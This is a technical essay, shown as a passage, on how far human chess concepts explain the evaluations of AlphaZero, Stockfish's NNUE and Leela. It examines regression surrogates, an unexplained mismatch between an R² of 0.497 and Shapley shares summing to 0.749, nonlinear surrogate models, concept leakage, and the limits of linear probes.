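For this regression, the researchers used only positions where the two sides had different counts of at least one piece type. This is sensible for estimating piece values, because all five labels are zero when the counts are level, so those positions contribute nothing. But an R² from this sample would be higher than one from all positions, because the sample leaves out the positions where piece counts explain nothing.

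### Six Stockfish terms over AlphaZero's training

The other AlphaZero regression used Stockfish 8's scores for material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. In the 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues found that material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. For the journal version, they repeated the analysis on three training runs, with three samples per run, and found that the weights for material and space already differed significantly from zero at 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps, and grew substantially from 32,000 onwards.

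The earlier dates don't necessarily contradict the preprint, since a weight can be distinguishable from zero long before it becomes large. Elsewhere in the journal version, the researchers write that AlphaZero mostly learned the importance of material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, found the same order as the regression, with material first and king safety later, without relying on Stockfish's formulas. He studied games between the saved networks before seeing the other results. He thought the network from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the one from 32,000 steps. The 32,000-step network won only one of 100 games against the one from 64,000 steps and lost 79. Kramnik thought those two differed mainly in how well they handled king safety in unbalanced positions.

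The size of the weights is harder to interpret. Because of the tanh, the effect of a weight depends on the starting value. With a weight of 0.5, one extra standard deviation of the label raises a predicted value of 0 to 0.46, but raises 0.76 only to 0.91. A weight also depends on how widely the network's values are spread. Suppose an early network's value is exactly tanh(0.2*m*) and a later one's is tanh(0.8*m*), where *m* is material in standard deviations. The later network's weight is four times as large, even though material fully explains the value in both networks.

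The reverse is possible too. If a later network keeps the 0.8 for material and adds knowledge that no label captures, the weight stays the same while R² falls. The published weights therefore leave open whether human concepts explained more or less of AlphaZero's evaluation as it got stronger, which is arguably the most interesting thing such a regression could show. (The probes give a hint in one case: Stockfish's threats score became harder to recover from the network late in training.)

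Imbalance contributed almost nothing to the regressions. In the journal version, it received a small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon returned to about zero. Because imbalance and material are collinear, the near-zero weight is weak evidence by itself. McGrath and colleagues also report that a linear probe can recover imbalance from the early layers but not from the last one before the output, which is consistent with the value not using imbalance directly.

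### No R² for AlphaZero

Neither the preprint, including its appendices, nor the main text of the journal version contains an R² for either regression. McGrath and colleagues call Stockfish's material term "strongly indicative" of AlphaZero's value but give no number. They had set aside 30,000 test positions, so calculating an R² would have taken little extra work.

The best-known study of human concepts in AlphaZero, by McGrath and colleagues, doesn't establish how much of the network's evaluation those concepts explain. Readers can't work it out from the regression weights, because they would also need the correlations among the labels and the spread of the network's values. No one outside DeepMind can rerun the regression, since the network is not public. The weights are a reasonable tool for what McGrath and colleagues set out to show, which was when concepts become important and how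 they compare with each other.

### The regression on NNUE

Pálsson and Björnsson used Stockfish 14.1, the newest release at the time. They drew 100,000 positions at random from a dataset generated by Leela and had Stockfish score each one, once with its handcrafted evaluation and once with NNUE. They then fitted a linear model to predict each score from the thirteen handcrafted terms. The regressions did not use Leela's own value for the positions.

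The network's design matters for the result. In NNUE, as Pálsson and Björnsson describe it, part of the score comes from a piece-square table, in which each piece adds a learned number that depends on its square. These numbers go straight to the output. The rest of the score comes from further layers, and the network uses one of eight versions of them depending on how many pieces are on the board.

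Stockfish's material term also gives each piece a value adjusted for its square. So NNUE contains a component with much the same form as the most important label. This should make NNUE easier to explain with that label than a network without such a table. On the other hand, a single set of weights has to fit all eight versions of the later layers.

Like McGrath and colleagues, Pálsson and Björnsson ran a regression on piece counts alone. The piece values again came out near the textbook ones, slightly lower for NNUE than for the handcrafted evaluation. In the doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson infers that NNUE gives more weight to other factors, such as where the pieces stand. But these values are all relative to a pawn, so the other pieces' values would also be lower if NNUE valued pawns slightly more, even with no extra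 weight on placement.

### The Shapley shares

The table below shows the shares from Pálsson and Björnsson for both evaluations. The last column, which is not in the paper, is each NNUE share divided by the NNUE total.

| Term | NNUE | Handcrafted evaluation | NNUE, as a percentage of its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 55.0% |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 25.0% |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7.3% |
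| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 5.3% |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 3.1% |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 2.5% |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.5% |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.3% |
| Pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.9% |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 | 100% |

Material accounts for nearly the same share of what the terms explain in NNUE (55%) as in the handcrafted evaluation (57%). Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that NNUE puts less weight on material, and material's raw share does fall from 0.573 in the handcrafted evaluation to 0.412 in NNUE. But the terms together explain less of NNUE, so most raw shares were bound to fall.

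Material and winnable together make up 80% of the explained part. Part of winnable's 25% is credit for the terms it reuses. The Shapley share doesn't show how much R² would drop without winnable, and Pálsson and Björnsson don't report unique contributions.

Passed pawns have a higher share in NNUE even before any adjustment, which supports the claim that the network gives them more importance. Space and threats have tiny shares in both evaluations. For threats, this fits the small bonuses the term gives even when a queen is hanging.

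Among the larger terms, king safety differs the most, explaining 8.6% of the handcrafted evaluation and 1.9% of NNUE's. Pálsson and Björnsson suppose that NNUE evaluates king safety better, and in individual positions they found that the handcrafted evaluation often overestimated attacks on the king. That supports their explanation, but the lower share alone would also fit others. NNUE might identify the same kings as in danger but give that danger less weight. The two evaluations might also be similar in most positions and differ in the few where the handcrafted penalty is very large. That penalty grows with the square of the danger, and a few large errors have a large effect on R².

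According to Pálsson and Björnsson, the two sets of weights disagree most on winnable, space and king safety, all of which have less weight in NNUE than in the handcrafted evaluation. Yet winnable has a larger Shapley share in NNUE. Its share can be larger while its weight is smaller because the share also includes credit for what winnable has in common with the other terms. Unlike the shares, the weights also depend on how widely each evaluation spreads its scores.

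### A regression with more specific concepts

Pálsson and Björnsson also ran a regression on NNUE with their own, more specific list of 23 concepts: the five piece counts, thirteen yes/no facts, and Stockfish's scores for mobility, passed pawns, threats, king safety and space.

All else being equal, NNUE gave a side a higher evaluation for having the bishop pair, control of an open file or connected rooks, and for facing doubled pawns, as a chess teacher would. Winnable was not among the labels, so an R² for this model would have avoided the problem of a label that already contains the total, but Pálsson and Björnsson published only the weights.

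### Half or three quarters?

The R² for the thirteen terms is 0.497 for NNUE and 0.999 for the handcrafted evaluation, according to the caption of the figure that shows their weights. In the text, Pálsson and Björnsson describe the NNUE result as less than 50%. A year later, Pálsson rounded it to approximately 50% in the thesis and reprinted the same Shapley table. Shapley shares of R² should add up to R², but the shares for NNUE add up to 0.749 instead of 0.497.

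Some possible explanations are easy to rule out, or nearly so:

- Rounding is far too small. Thirteen shares rounded to three decimals can change the total by at most 0.0065.
- Random sampling of the orders affects only the individual shares, not their total.
- Overfitting can't account for a gap of 0.25 either. Thirteen weights fitted to 100,000 independent positions inflate R² by about 0.0001. Even if many positions came from the same games, the effect would remain tiny.
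- If the researchers had used the correlation instead of its square for the shares, the column would add up to the square root of 0.497, which is 0.705.
- The shares would exceed R² if the model without any labels scored below zero. To produce this gap it would need an R² of −0.252, meaning that its constant prediction was half a standard deviation away from the average. The same mistake would probably have pushed the handcrafted column above 1 as well, and that column adds up to 1.000.

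The two figures more likely come from different data, or from scores that the researchers processed differently. Such a difference would not be visible in the handcrafted column, because its R² will be close to 1 in almost any sample.

The share of variance left unexplained is 0.503 in one case and 0.251 in the sample behind the Shapley table. If the typical error was the same in both, NNUE's scores had about twice the variance in the Shapley sample. The factor of almost exactly two may be a coincidence, but choosing positions with more lopsided material can easily produce a difference this large.

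A few extreme positions could also produce much of the gap. Suppose NNUE's scores average zero, with a variance of 4 pawns squared. The surrogate is typically off by one pawn, but in one position out of a hundred a queen is hanging, and there NNUE's score is ten pawns while the surrogate predicts zero. The average squared error is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, for an R² of 0.50. Removing these positions would lower the error to 1 and the variance to 3.03, and raise R² to 0.67. Capping very large scores would have a similar effect. Pálsson and Björnsson don't mention either step, so this is a guess.

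The 0.497 figure is better supported. It comes directly from fitting the full model, and it agrees with what the researchers write in the paper and the thesis. These statements probably all go back to one calculation, so they don't confirm each other. Readers have to add up the 0.749 themselves, and Pálsson and Björnsson may never have done so. Pálsson links to a public code repository for the thesis, which should allow someone to rerun both calculations and find out why the figures differ.

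At an R² of 0.497, the surrogate's typical error is 71% as large as the error from always guessing the average score. At 0.749, it would be 50% as large. Neither is accurate enough to replace NNUE in a game, where the engine has to choose between moves that lead to similar positions.

The discrepancy also affects the individual shares. If R² is really 0.497, the shares of 0.412 for material and 0.187 for winnable can't both be right, because they add up to 0.599. Scaling every share down by a third would give material 0.273 and winnable 0.124, but this assumes that all the shares shrink proportionally. If the two samples differed mainly in how lopsided the material was, material's share would shrink more than the others. The ranking of the top few terms is probably reliable, but the exact percentages are not.

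The paper and the thesis describe the same result differently. In the paper, Pálsson and Björnsson take the R² as a sign of considerable disagreement between the two evaluations. In the thesis, Pálsson presents it as evidence that the network contains a substantial amount of knowledge that humans can explain. Both descriptions are fair for an R² of one half, but someone who reads only the paper will get a different impression of NNUE from someone who reads only the thesis.

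### Nothing comparable for Leela

No published study appears to have regressed Leela's value estimate on Stockfish's terms or on any similar list of human concepts, so there is no R² to report. This is surprising, because Leela's networks are public, the old versions of Stockfish are free, and the analysis could run on one ordinary graphics card.

In the closest work, *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* looks for Stockfish's terms inside a Leela network, as a probe does, and Press and Golubev tested their concepts against Stockfish's evaluation. Neither measures how much of Leela's value human concepts explain, and nothing else from 2025 or 2026 seems to.

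### Which results can be compared

| Network or evaluation | Target | Labels | Positions | Model | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Raw value | 5 piece counts | 100,000 from human games, with unequal piece counts | tanh, absolute loss | Not reported |
| AlphaZero | Raw value | 6 terms from Stockfish 8 | 100,000 from human games, plus 30,000 for testing | tanh, absolute loss | Not reported |
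| NNUE (Stockfish 14.1) | Static score | 5 piece counts | 100,000 from Leela's data | Straight line | Not reported |
| NNUE (Stockfish 14.1) | Static score | 13 handcrafted terms | 100,000 from Leela's data | Straight line, least squares | 0.497 (the Shapley shares add up to 0.749) |
| NNUE (Stockfish 14.1) | Static score | 23 mixed concepts | 100,000 from Leela's data | Straight line | Not reported |
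| Handcrafted evaluation (Stockfish 14.1) | Static score | 13 handcrafted terms | 100,000 from Leela's data | Straight line, least squares | 0.999 (the Shapley shares add up to 1.000) |
| Leela | None | None | None | None | No study found |

The only two R² scores in the table can be compared fairly because they come from the same study, with the same labels and the same kind of model. The comparison is less informative than it looks, though, because a score near 1 for the handcrafted evaluation confirms that the researchers extracted the terms correctly. A much lower score would have suggested an extraction error. The missing 0.001 may come from adjustments that Stockfish makes after adding up the terms, such as shrinking the evaluation as the fifty-move counter rises.

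Comparing AlphaZero's weights at different stages of training is also a reasonable way to see which concepts came first, because the labels stay the same throughout. Determining whether human concepts explained more of the value at one stage than at another would require an R² for each stage.

The piece values for AlphaZero and NNUE can be roughly compared because both studies divide each piece's weight by that of a pawn. Both sets of values roughly match those in textbooks. Small differences between the two sets could come from the samples, since one study used human games and the other used positions from Leela.

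AlphaZero's weights and NNUE's Shapley shares measure different things. For example, space was among the first concepts to get a significant weight in AlphaZero, while its share in NNUE is 0.002. This doesn't show that space affects AlphaZero's evaluation more than NNUE's, because a significant weight can still be small and the definitions come from versions of Stockfish five years apart. The AlphaZero regression also had no labels for passed pawns or winnable, so its other terms may have been credited with some of what those two would have explained.

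NNUE's 50% may not hold for AlphaZero or Leela, whose R² could be well above or well below it. The first NNUE networks learned from searches that used the handcrafted evaluation, and later ones may still partly reflect it. AlphaZero and Leela did not learn from that evaluation, so its terms might explain less of their values. But their values are limited to the range from −1 to +1, so a surrogate with a tanh output can't be wrong by ten pawns, which might raise R².

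## Testing for interactions with nonlinear models

A weighted sum of Stockfish's thirteen handcrafted terms explains about half of the variance in NNUE's score. The rest may arise because NNUE uses facts about the board that the terms leave out, or because it combines the same facts in a way that no weighted sum can match. Fitting a more flexible model to the same labels helps distinguish these two explanations.

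Pálsson and Björnsson didn't try nonlinear models. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, they say they chose a linear model mainly because the handcrafted terms are designed to add up to the handcrafted evaluation. That is a good reason to use a linear model for the handcrafted evaluation, but NNUE's evaluation doesn't have to be a sum of such terms.

### Three parts of the variance

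Let $c$ stand for all the labels of a position. Many positions can share the same $c$, and the best prediction anyone can make from the labels alone is the average value of those positions, $E[v \mid c]$. The variance of the value then splits in two:

$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{Var}(E[v \mid c]) + E[\text{Var}(v \mid c)]$$

The first term measures how much these averages differ across sets of labels. The second measures how much the value varies among positions with identical labels. A chess network always gives the same value for the same input, so the second term comes entirely from information the labels lack, rather than partly from noise as in many fields. If the labels are piece counts, the missing information includes where the pieces stand. For AlphaZero it can also include castling rights, repetitions and the move counters.

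A linear model usually captures only part of the first term. For any surrogate $g(c)$, the mean squared error is

$$E[(v-g(c))^2] = E[\text{Var}(v \mid c)] + E\big[(E[v \mid c]-g(c))^2\big],$$

because deviations from the average cancel out among positions with the same labels. A better surrogate can reduce the last term to zero but can't touch the one before it.

Suppose one side is exactly a pawn up in every position of a sample, and that side is the player to move half the time. Half of the positions have opposite-coloured bishops. The pawn is worth 0.1 to its owner in those positions and 0.4 in the rest. A factor that no label captures adds or subtracts 0.1 from the evaluation at random.

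| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by a linear model | 0.0625 | 0.658 |
| Added by a flexible model of the same labels | 0.0225 | 0.237 |
| Not determined by the labels | 0.0100 | 0.105 |

The linear model can only give the pawn its average worth of 0.25. It gives opposite-coloured bishops a weight of zero, because they lower the value when the player to move has the extra pawn and raise it when the opponent does. Someone who read only the weights would conclude that opposite-coloured bishops don't matter.

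With real data nobody knows $E[v \mid c]$, and a fitted model only approximates it. Sampling error aside, the model's R² on held-out games is a lower bound on the share of the variance in $v$ that the labels determine. If the labels are coarse, researchers can also estimate the rest without a model, by grouping positions with identical labels and measuring the variance of $v$ within each group. For example, two positions with the same piece counts and values of 0.3 and −0.1 give a sample variance of 0.08. This works for piece counts, but hardly any two middlegame positions match on all thirteen Stockfish terms.

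### Interactions between chess concepts

King safety is another concept whose effect depends on the rest of the board. An exposed king might lower its owner's evaluation by 0.30 when the opponent has a queen and by 0.05 when the queens are gone. A passed pawn usually matters more as pieces leave the board, because fewer are left to stop it. Stockfish's terms already include some of these interactions, so a nonlinear model would probably improve on a linear one more with simpler labels, such as the number of pawns in front of the king.

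Researchers can also test a single interaction directly on the network. For *DeepChess* (2017), a neural evaluator that works from the raw board, the developers built pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which had a given feature. An interaction takes four versions of a position instead of two. For king safety and queens, it is

$$(v_{\text{exposed, queens}} - v_{\text{safe, queens}}) - (v_{\text{exposed, no queens}} - v_{\text{safe, no queens}}),$$

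which comes to −0.30 − (−0.05) = −0.25 with the figures above. This requires no surrogate, but it is only as good as the edited positions, and removing the queens often changes more than king safety.

In the most extreme case, neither label has any effect on average. Take two independent labels $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let $v = 0.5ab$. The average value is 0 whether $a$ is +1 or −1, and the same is true for $b$. Both labels therefore have zero correlation with the value. The best linear model predicts 0 everywhere and has an R² of 0, while a model that can multiply the labels has an R² of 1. A researcher who screened labels one at a time by their correlation with the value would discard both.

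This can easily happen by accident. Let $a$ record which side has an extra pawn and $b$ whose turn it is, with +1 for White in both cases. The value from the point of view of the player to move is then the product $ab$. The linear model fails only because the material label is given from White's point of view instead. So if a flexible model does far better than a linear one, it is worth checking the signs of the labels before looking for subtle chess knowledge.

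The bounded value scale also creates apparent interactions, because an extra pawn adds almost nothing when the same side is already a queen ahead. Using a tanh output in every model, including the linear one, corrects for this.

### From phase weights to neural networks

The models below are listed roughly from least to most flexible. Researchers can fit each one to the same labels and positions and see how much R² rises at each step.

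| Model | What it can represent | What a gain in R² suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, separate weights for each phase | A passed pawn that counts for more in the endgame | Concepts change in importance as pieces come off |
| Additive, with a curve for each label | A fourth safe square that helps a knight less than the first | The linear model used the wrong scale for a concept |
| Additive, plus pairs of labels | An extra pawn that is worth less with opposite-coloured bishops | The effect of one concept depends on another |
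| Boosted decision trees | Combinations of several labels, with sudden jumps | Three or more concepts matter jointly, or there are thresholds |
| Neural network | Nearly any function of the labels | The simpler models still missed some structure |

For NNUE, a study could fit eight linear models, one for each piece-count range the network uses. A better fit than a single linear model would show that the weights need to vary with piece count, without requiring more complicated chess concepts. Later models should keep the piece-count range as an input. Otherwise, any measured gain would combine the benefit of new effects with the loss from leaving out piece count.

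Curves and interactions can be hard to tell apart. If two labels are almost perfectly correlated, their product is nearly the same as the square of either one, so a curve can fit the same pattern as an interaction. Fitting the curves first attributes this overlap to them. The same problem arises when dividing credit among correlated labels in a linear model.

Thirteen labels form a manageable 78 pairs. The 116 custom labels of McGrath and colleagues would form 6,670, so some pairs would look useful by chance, and the ones to keep should be chosen using a separate set of validation games. Pairs may also not be enough, because the value of an extra pawn can depend both on whether the bishops are opposite-coloured and on whether queens and rooks remain. Opposite-coloured bishops help the defender when only bishops and pawns are left, but players generally say that they help the attacker when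 queens and rooks are on the board.

Boosted trees can find such combinations without a list of candidates. The program fits a small decision tree, fits another to the errors that remain, and adds up hundreds of them. The depth of the trees limits how many labels can interact. Trees with a single split use one label each, so their sum is an additive model. Trees of depth two can represent interactions between pairs of labels, and trees of depth three can represent interactions among three. Comparing R² at different depths therefore shows roughly how many labels interact at once. But the program builds each tree one split at a time, and in the pure product above the first split doesn't improve the fit, so the program may stop there and miss the interaction.

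A neural network has no such limit, but it is a useful check on the trees. If two very different flexible models reach about the same R² on held-out games, both may be close to the highest R² the labels allow. Error margins should be for the difference in R² between two models, which is often much more certain than either R² because both models are tested on the same difficult positions.

### Checkers and Othello

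No published chess study appears to have compared linear and nonlinear surrogates on the same concept labels. The DeepChess paper argues that a nonlinear evaluator has far more potential than a linear sum of features. But its network receives the whole board, so its play can't show whether an advantage comes from combining its inputs better or from having more information. Björkqvist used boosted trees with handcrafted features, but to predict how difficult chess puzzles are. Pálsson used boosted trees as a surrogate, but for the importance of individual pieces in Breakthrough, a much simpler board game.

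Programmers of other games have made closer comparisons. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel tested two ways of combining the same 27 handwritten measures of a checkers position. One was a weighted sum. The other used nine "signature tables", each with an entry for every combination of values of three measures, and further tables to combine the results.

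Samuel scored both methods by how they ranked the moves that masters had played in recorded games. On average, the master's move ranked above 63% of the alternatives with the weighted sum and above 74% with the tables (scores of 0.26 and 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1). The sum stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, while the tables needed about 175,000. After 100,000 positions, some table entries were still empty because those combinations had never come up.

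However, Samuel's linear method was a weak baseline. It set each measure's weight by how well that measure alone predicted the masters' moves, ignoring overlap with the other 26. A joint fit, such as least squares, might have narrowed the gap. Samuel scored the methods on how they ranked moves, so we can't tell from his figures how much R² would have risen.

Buro's *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (1995) found the opposite for Othello. The program combined thirteen features either linearly or with a quadratic formula that also included their squares and products. The best linear version beat the quadratic one by 116 wins to 69, with 15 draws. The quadratic formula was slower to compute, but it had no advantage even when given enough extra time to search as many positions as the linear one.

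The quadratic formula assumes that the features follow a normal distribution, and its squared and product terms matter only if the features' variances or correlations differ between won and lost positions. Buro found almost no difference, and concludes that correlation among features does not by itself justify a nonlinear model. In chess also, material and mobility may be strongly correlated, yet each may add a fixed amount to the value regardless of the other.

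The two results may differ because Buro and Samuel used different features. Most of Buro's features scored the pattern of discs along a whole line of the board, so they already included interactions between squares, while Samuel's were simpler. If this is the reason, a nonlinear model should improve on a linear one more when the inputs are piece counts and yes/no facts than when they are Stockfish's terms, but this would need to be tested on a chess network.

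### When the labels identify the position

A flexible model can reach a high R² even if Leela uses ideas that no human has ever had. For example, 64 labels, one for what stands on each square, describe the whole board. Anyone can understand a label such as "White has a knight on f3". A large neural network trained on these labels could predict Leela's value almost perfectly, but it would be another chess network, as hard to understand as Leela.

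Labels with more familiar names can come close to this. Thirteen scores with ten levels each have ten trillion possible combinations, so in a sample of 100,000 positions, few may share all thirteen scores. Small differences in Stockfish's material score also carry information about where the pieces stand. A linear model can make little use of this information, but a flexible one can combine it with information from other labels to partly reconstruct the board and recompute the value from it.

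Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem with concept bottleneck models, which first predict human concepts from an input and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model must tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". With true yes/no labels and equally common digits, accuracy can't exceed 60%, because the other eight digits all get "no" for both concepts and half of them are odd. But the model's first stage passes on probabilities instead. A 5 may look slightly more like a 3 than a 6 does, and the second stage can use that difference to guess that the 5 is odd. The researchers call this information leakage.

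*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, as a predicted concept containing more information about the answer than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $\hat C_i$ the predicted concept, $C_i$ the true one and $Y$ the answer. Low leakage doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain anything. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), three types of model had leakage scores between 0.05 and 0.11. A fourth scored only 0.002, but it bypassed the concepts and made its predictions from the image.

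These scores would not detect the problem in chess, where the extra information is in the true labels. A program calculates chess labels exactly, so the "predicted" label is the true one and task leakage is zero by definition.

One remedy that does apply to chess is rounding the concept scores. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that round each predicted concept to yes or no before using it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that binary concepts still leak, though less. Chess researchers could round each score to, say, five levels, much as Samuel did to keep the signature tables small. If rounding barely changes the linear model's R² but removes the flexible model's gain, the gain probably came from details of the scores that have little to do with the concepts.

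### Controls

- Held-out games: these catch memorised positions, but not a model that has learned to reconstruct boards from labels, because it can do the same in new games.
- Shuffled labels: if each position gets the labels of another position, chosen at random, R² on held-out games should be about zero. A clearly positive score points to an error in the procedure. A good result doesn't rule out reconstruction, since shuffled labels no longer describe the right board.
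- Random labels: McGrath and colleagues used random numbers as a control for their probes, but a number drawn afresh for each position contains nothing about the board. A surrogate needs random *rules*. For example, a program can assign a random weight to every piece on every square and add up the weights for each position. With as many of these labels as there are concepts, rounded to the same number of levels, the flexible model shows how much it can extract from labels that mean nothing to a chess player. If it improves on the linear model as much as it does with human concepts, the improvement says little about the concepts.
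- Few labels: a gain that appears with five or six broad concepts is easier to believe than one that needs a hundred narrow ones. Plotting both models' R² against the number of labels shows where the gain starts.
- Depth limits: when trees of depth two already provide most of the gain, researchers can list the pairs responsible and ask a strong player whether they make sense. A gain that requires depth ten may be real, but hardly anyone could state it as a rule of chess.
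- An unrelated target: the same flexible model can try to predict something that none of the labels is supposed to describe, such as whether White's king is on a dark square. If it does much better than guessing, the labels contain more about the board than their names suggest.

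## Probing inside the network, and why it favours concepts people can name

Most of the evidence for human concepts in chess networks comes from probes, which predict a concept label from the network's activations. Probes succeed on many human concepts in AlphaZero and Leela, but their scores don't measure how much of the network's evaluation those concepts explain. The method is also biased towards concepts that people have already named, because a probe can't test for any others.

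### The AlphaZero probes

For a label with a range of values, such as mobility, each probe that McGrath and colleagues fitted is a weighted sum of the 16,384 activations after one block of the network. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^{\top}z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |b|\right),$$

where $z_n$ holds the activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is its label. The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which is why the researchers call the probes sparse. Without the penalty and a separate test set, the scores would look too good: 16,384 weights fitted to 100,000 positions can explain about 16% of the variance in pure noise.

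For yes/no labels, the probe turns the weighted sum into a probability. McGrath and colleagues picked equal numbers of positions with and without the concept and scored each probe as twice its accuracy minus one. Guessing therefore scores 0, and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

They compared the results with three controls:

- The same probe on the network's input. The input already contains nearly everything the labels describe, and no later layer can add information about the board. What the network can do is make a concept easier to read with a simple formula, so any gain over the input measures that.
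- The same probe on an untrained network. Mixing the input in thousands of random ways can also make a concept easier to read, without any learning.
- Random numbers in place of the label. Here R² was zero at every layer and every stage of training.

The most ambitious label was Stockfish 8's total score, for which R² exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks in networks trained for at least 64,000 steps. R² was very low early in training, began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. For many other concepts too, scores climb through the early blocks and stay flat from about the tenth. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts.

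In well-trained networks, the R² for a few concepts (threats, imbalance and Stockfish's material score) peaks in an early block and then drops sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either discards these concepts after using them or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't detect. They conclude that such concepts probably don't feed directly into the value. This is hard to reconcile with their surrogate model, in which material strongly predicted the value, unless "directly" refers only to the last few layers.

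In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated part of this work on Leela's T30 networks, which are publicly available and have almost the same design as AlphaZero's. They probed twelve copies from different stages of training for eight yes/no concepts, such as being in check, having more material than the opponent and being able to capture the enemy queen. The results closely resembled AlphaZero's. During training, the networks came to represent check strongly first, then threats to either queen. The pawn concepts were clearer in earlier blocks.

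Hammersborg and Strümke's replication makes it unlikely that the original findings were a quirk of one private network. But they tested only simple facts about the board and none of Stockfish's scores, so they did not check the original R² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score.

### A perfect probe for a quarter of the value

Suppose a network's value estimate is

$$v = A + B,$$

where $A$ is a concept with a name and $B$ is something nobody has described. The two are independent, with variances of 1 and 3, and the network stores each in its own activation until it adds them up in the last step. A probe recovers $A$ perfectly, so its R² is 1. A surrogate model that knows $A$ exactly has an R² of only

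$$\frac{1}{1+3} = 0.25.$$

$A$ would explain 91% of the value if the variance of $B$ were 0.1, and 1% if it were 99. The probe for $A$ would score 1 in every case, because fitting it doesn't use $v$.

An R² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score means that a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations accounts for more than three quarters of the variance in Stockfish's score. It doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's own evaluation Stockfish's score explains. AlphaZero's activations could encode Stockfish's score perfectly even if AlphaZero based most of its evaluation on other information.

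The example also offers another explanation for scores that fall in later layers. If the last layer holds only the sum $v$, the best linear prediction of $A$ from it has an R² of 0.25, so the probe's score drops from 1 to 0.25 at the point where the network uses $A$. A drop like the one for material can therefore occur even if the value depends quite heavily on material.

A probe's accuracy on balanced samples also doesn't show how much of the variance in the engine's evaluation a feature explains. A rare feature explains little of that variance, even if it decides the games in which it appears. But a probe trained and tested on equal numbers of positions with and without the feature could be as accurate as a probe for a common one.

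### Linear and nonlinear probes

A low score can result from the probe rather than the network. McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict each side's piece count from any layer, even the input, but could predict the difference between the two counts only after training. Yet this difference is a linear function of the input, since it is just one side's total minus the other's, so a linear probe without a penalty would predict it exactly. The researchers conclude that the penalty kept the probe from using enough of the input.

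We can see how large this effect might be with an invented concept that has a variance of 1 and is the sum of $n$ independent activations of equal variance. The right weight for each is 1. With $\lambda = 0.003$, the smallest penalty McGrath and colleagues tried for such labels, the probe shrinks every weight by $0.0015n$, so that

$$R^2 = 1 - (0.0015\,n)^2.$$

R² falls as a concept is spread over more activations, even though the activations determine the concept completely in each case. It is practically 1 for a concept stored in one activation, 0.85 for one spread over 256, and 0.17 for one spread over 608. A piece-count difference read from the input needs about 608 weights, because there are 608 ways to place a pawn, knight, bishop, rook or queen of either colour on a square where it can legally stand. Part of the rise in scores through AlphaZero's early blocks may therefore come from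 the network storing a concept more compactly, even when the concept was simple to calculate from the start.

A more flexible probe avoids this problem, but if it is powerful enough, it can compute the concept itself from whatever information about the board the activations contain, much as a flexible surrogate can reconstruct a position from its labels. McGrath and colleagues kept their probes simple for that reason.

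Testing a probe on an untrained network helps show whether its accuracy reflects what the trained network learned or what the probe itself learned. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes recovered the board state poorly from the network's activations, and a small neural probe did much better. On a network with random weights, the neural probe got about 26% of the answers wrong, barely better than the linear probe. Its extra accuracy on the trained network therefore depended on what that network had learned.

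The most careful comparison for chess is *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, by Pálsson and Björnsson (2024). They began with a test case where they knew the answer. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to reduce a chess position from 768 numbers to 32. It rebuilt positions with 99.7% accuracy, so the 32 numbers had to contain nearly everything about the board, including whether White still had a queen.

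As training went on, the rebuilt positions showed the queen more reliably. A linear probe on the 32 numbers at first improved and then got worse, while a neural probe followed the true trend much better. Someone using only the linear probe would have concluded that the network was losing information about the queen. The falling scores in AlphaZero's later layers may mislead in the same way, though AlphaZero has 16,384 activations per block and much less need to compress.

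### Engines that never saw a bishop pair

Pálsson and Björnsson then asked whether probe accuracy indicates how much a concept matters to an engine. They trained Stockfish's NNUE once on a full dataset generated by Leela and six more times with one concept hidden each time. To hide the bishop pair, for example, they discarded every training position in which only one side had it. They then had each handicapped engine play 9,000 games against the regular one and used its loss in Elo to measure the hidden concept's importance.

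| Hidden concept | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

They made up the last concept as one that should be irrelevant, and its effect is within the margin of error.

Next, they probed the second layer of each network for the same concepts, using a million positions from Lichess. They used three kinds of probe: ridge (a linear model), boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The probes were almost equally accurate for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although hiding the bishop pair lowered Elo more than twice as much as hiding the knight pair. Over all six concepts, accuracy and Elo loss correlated as follows.

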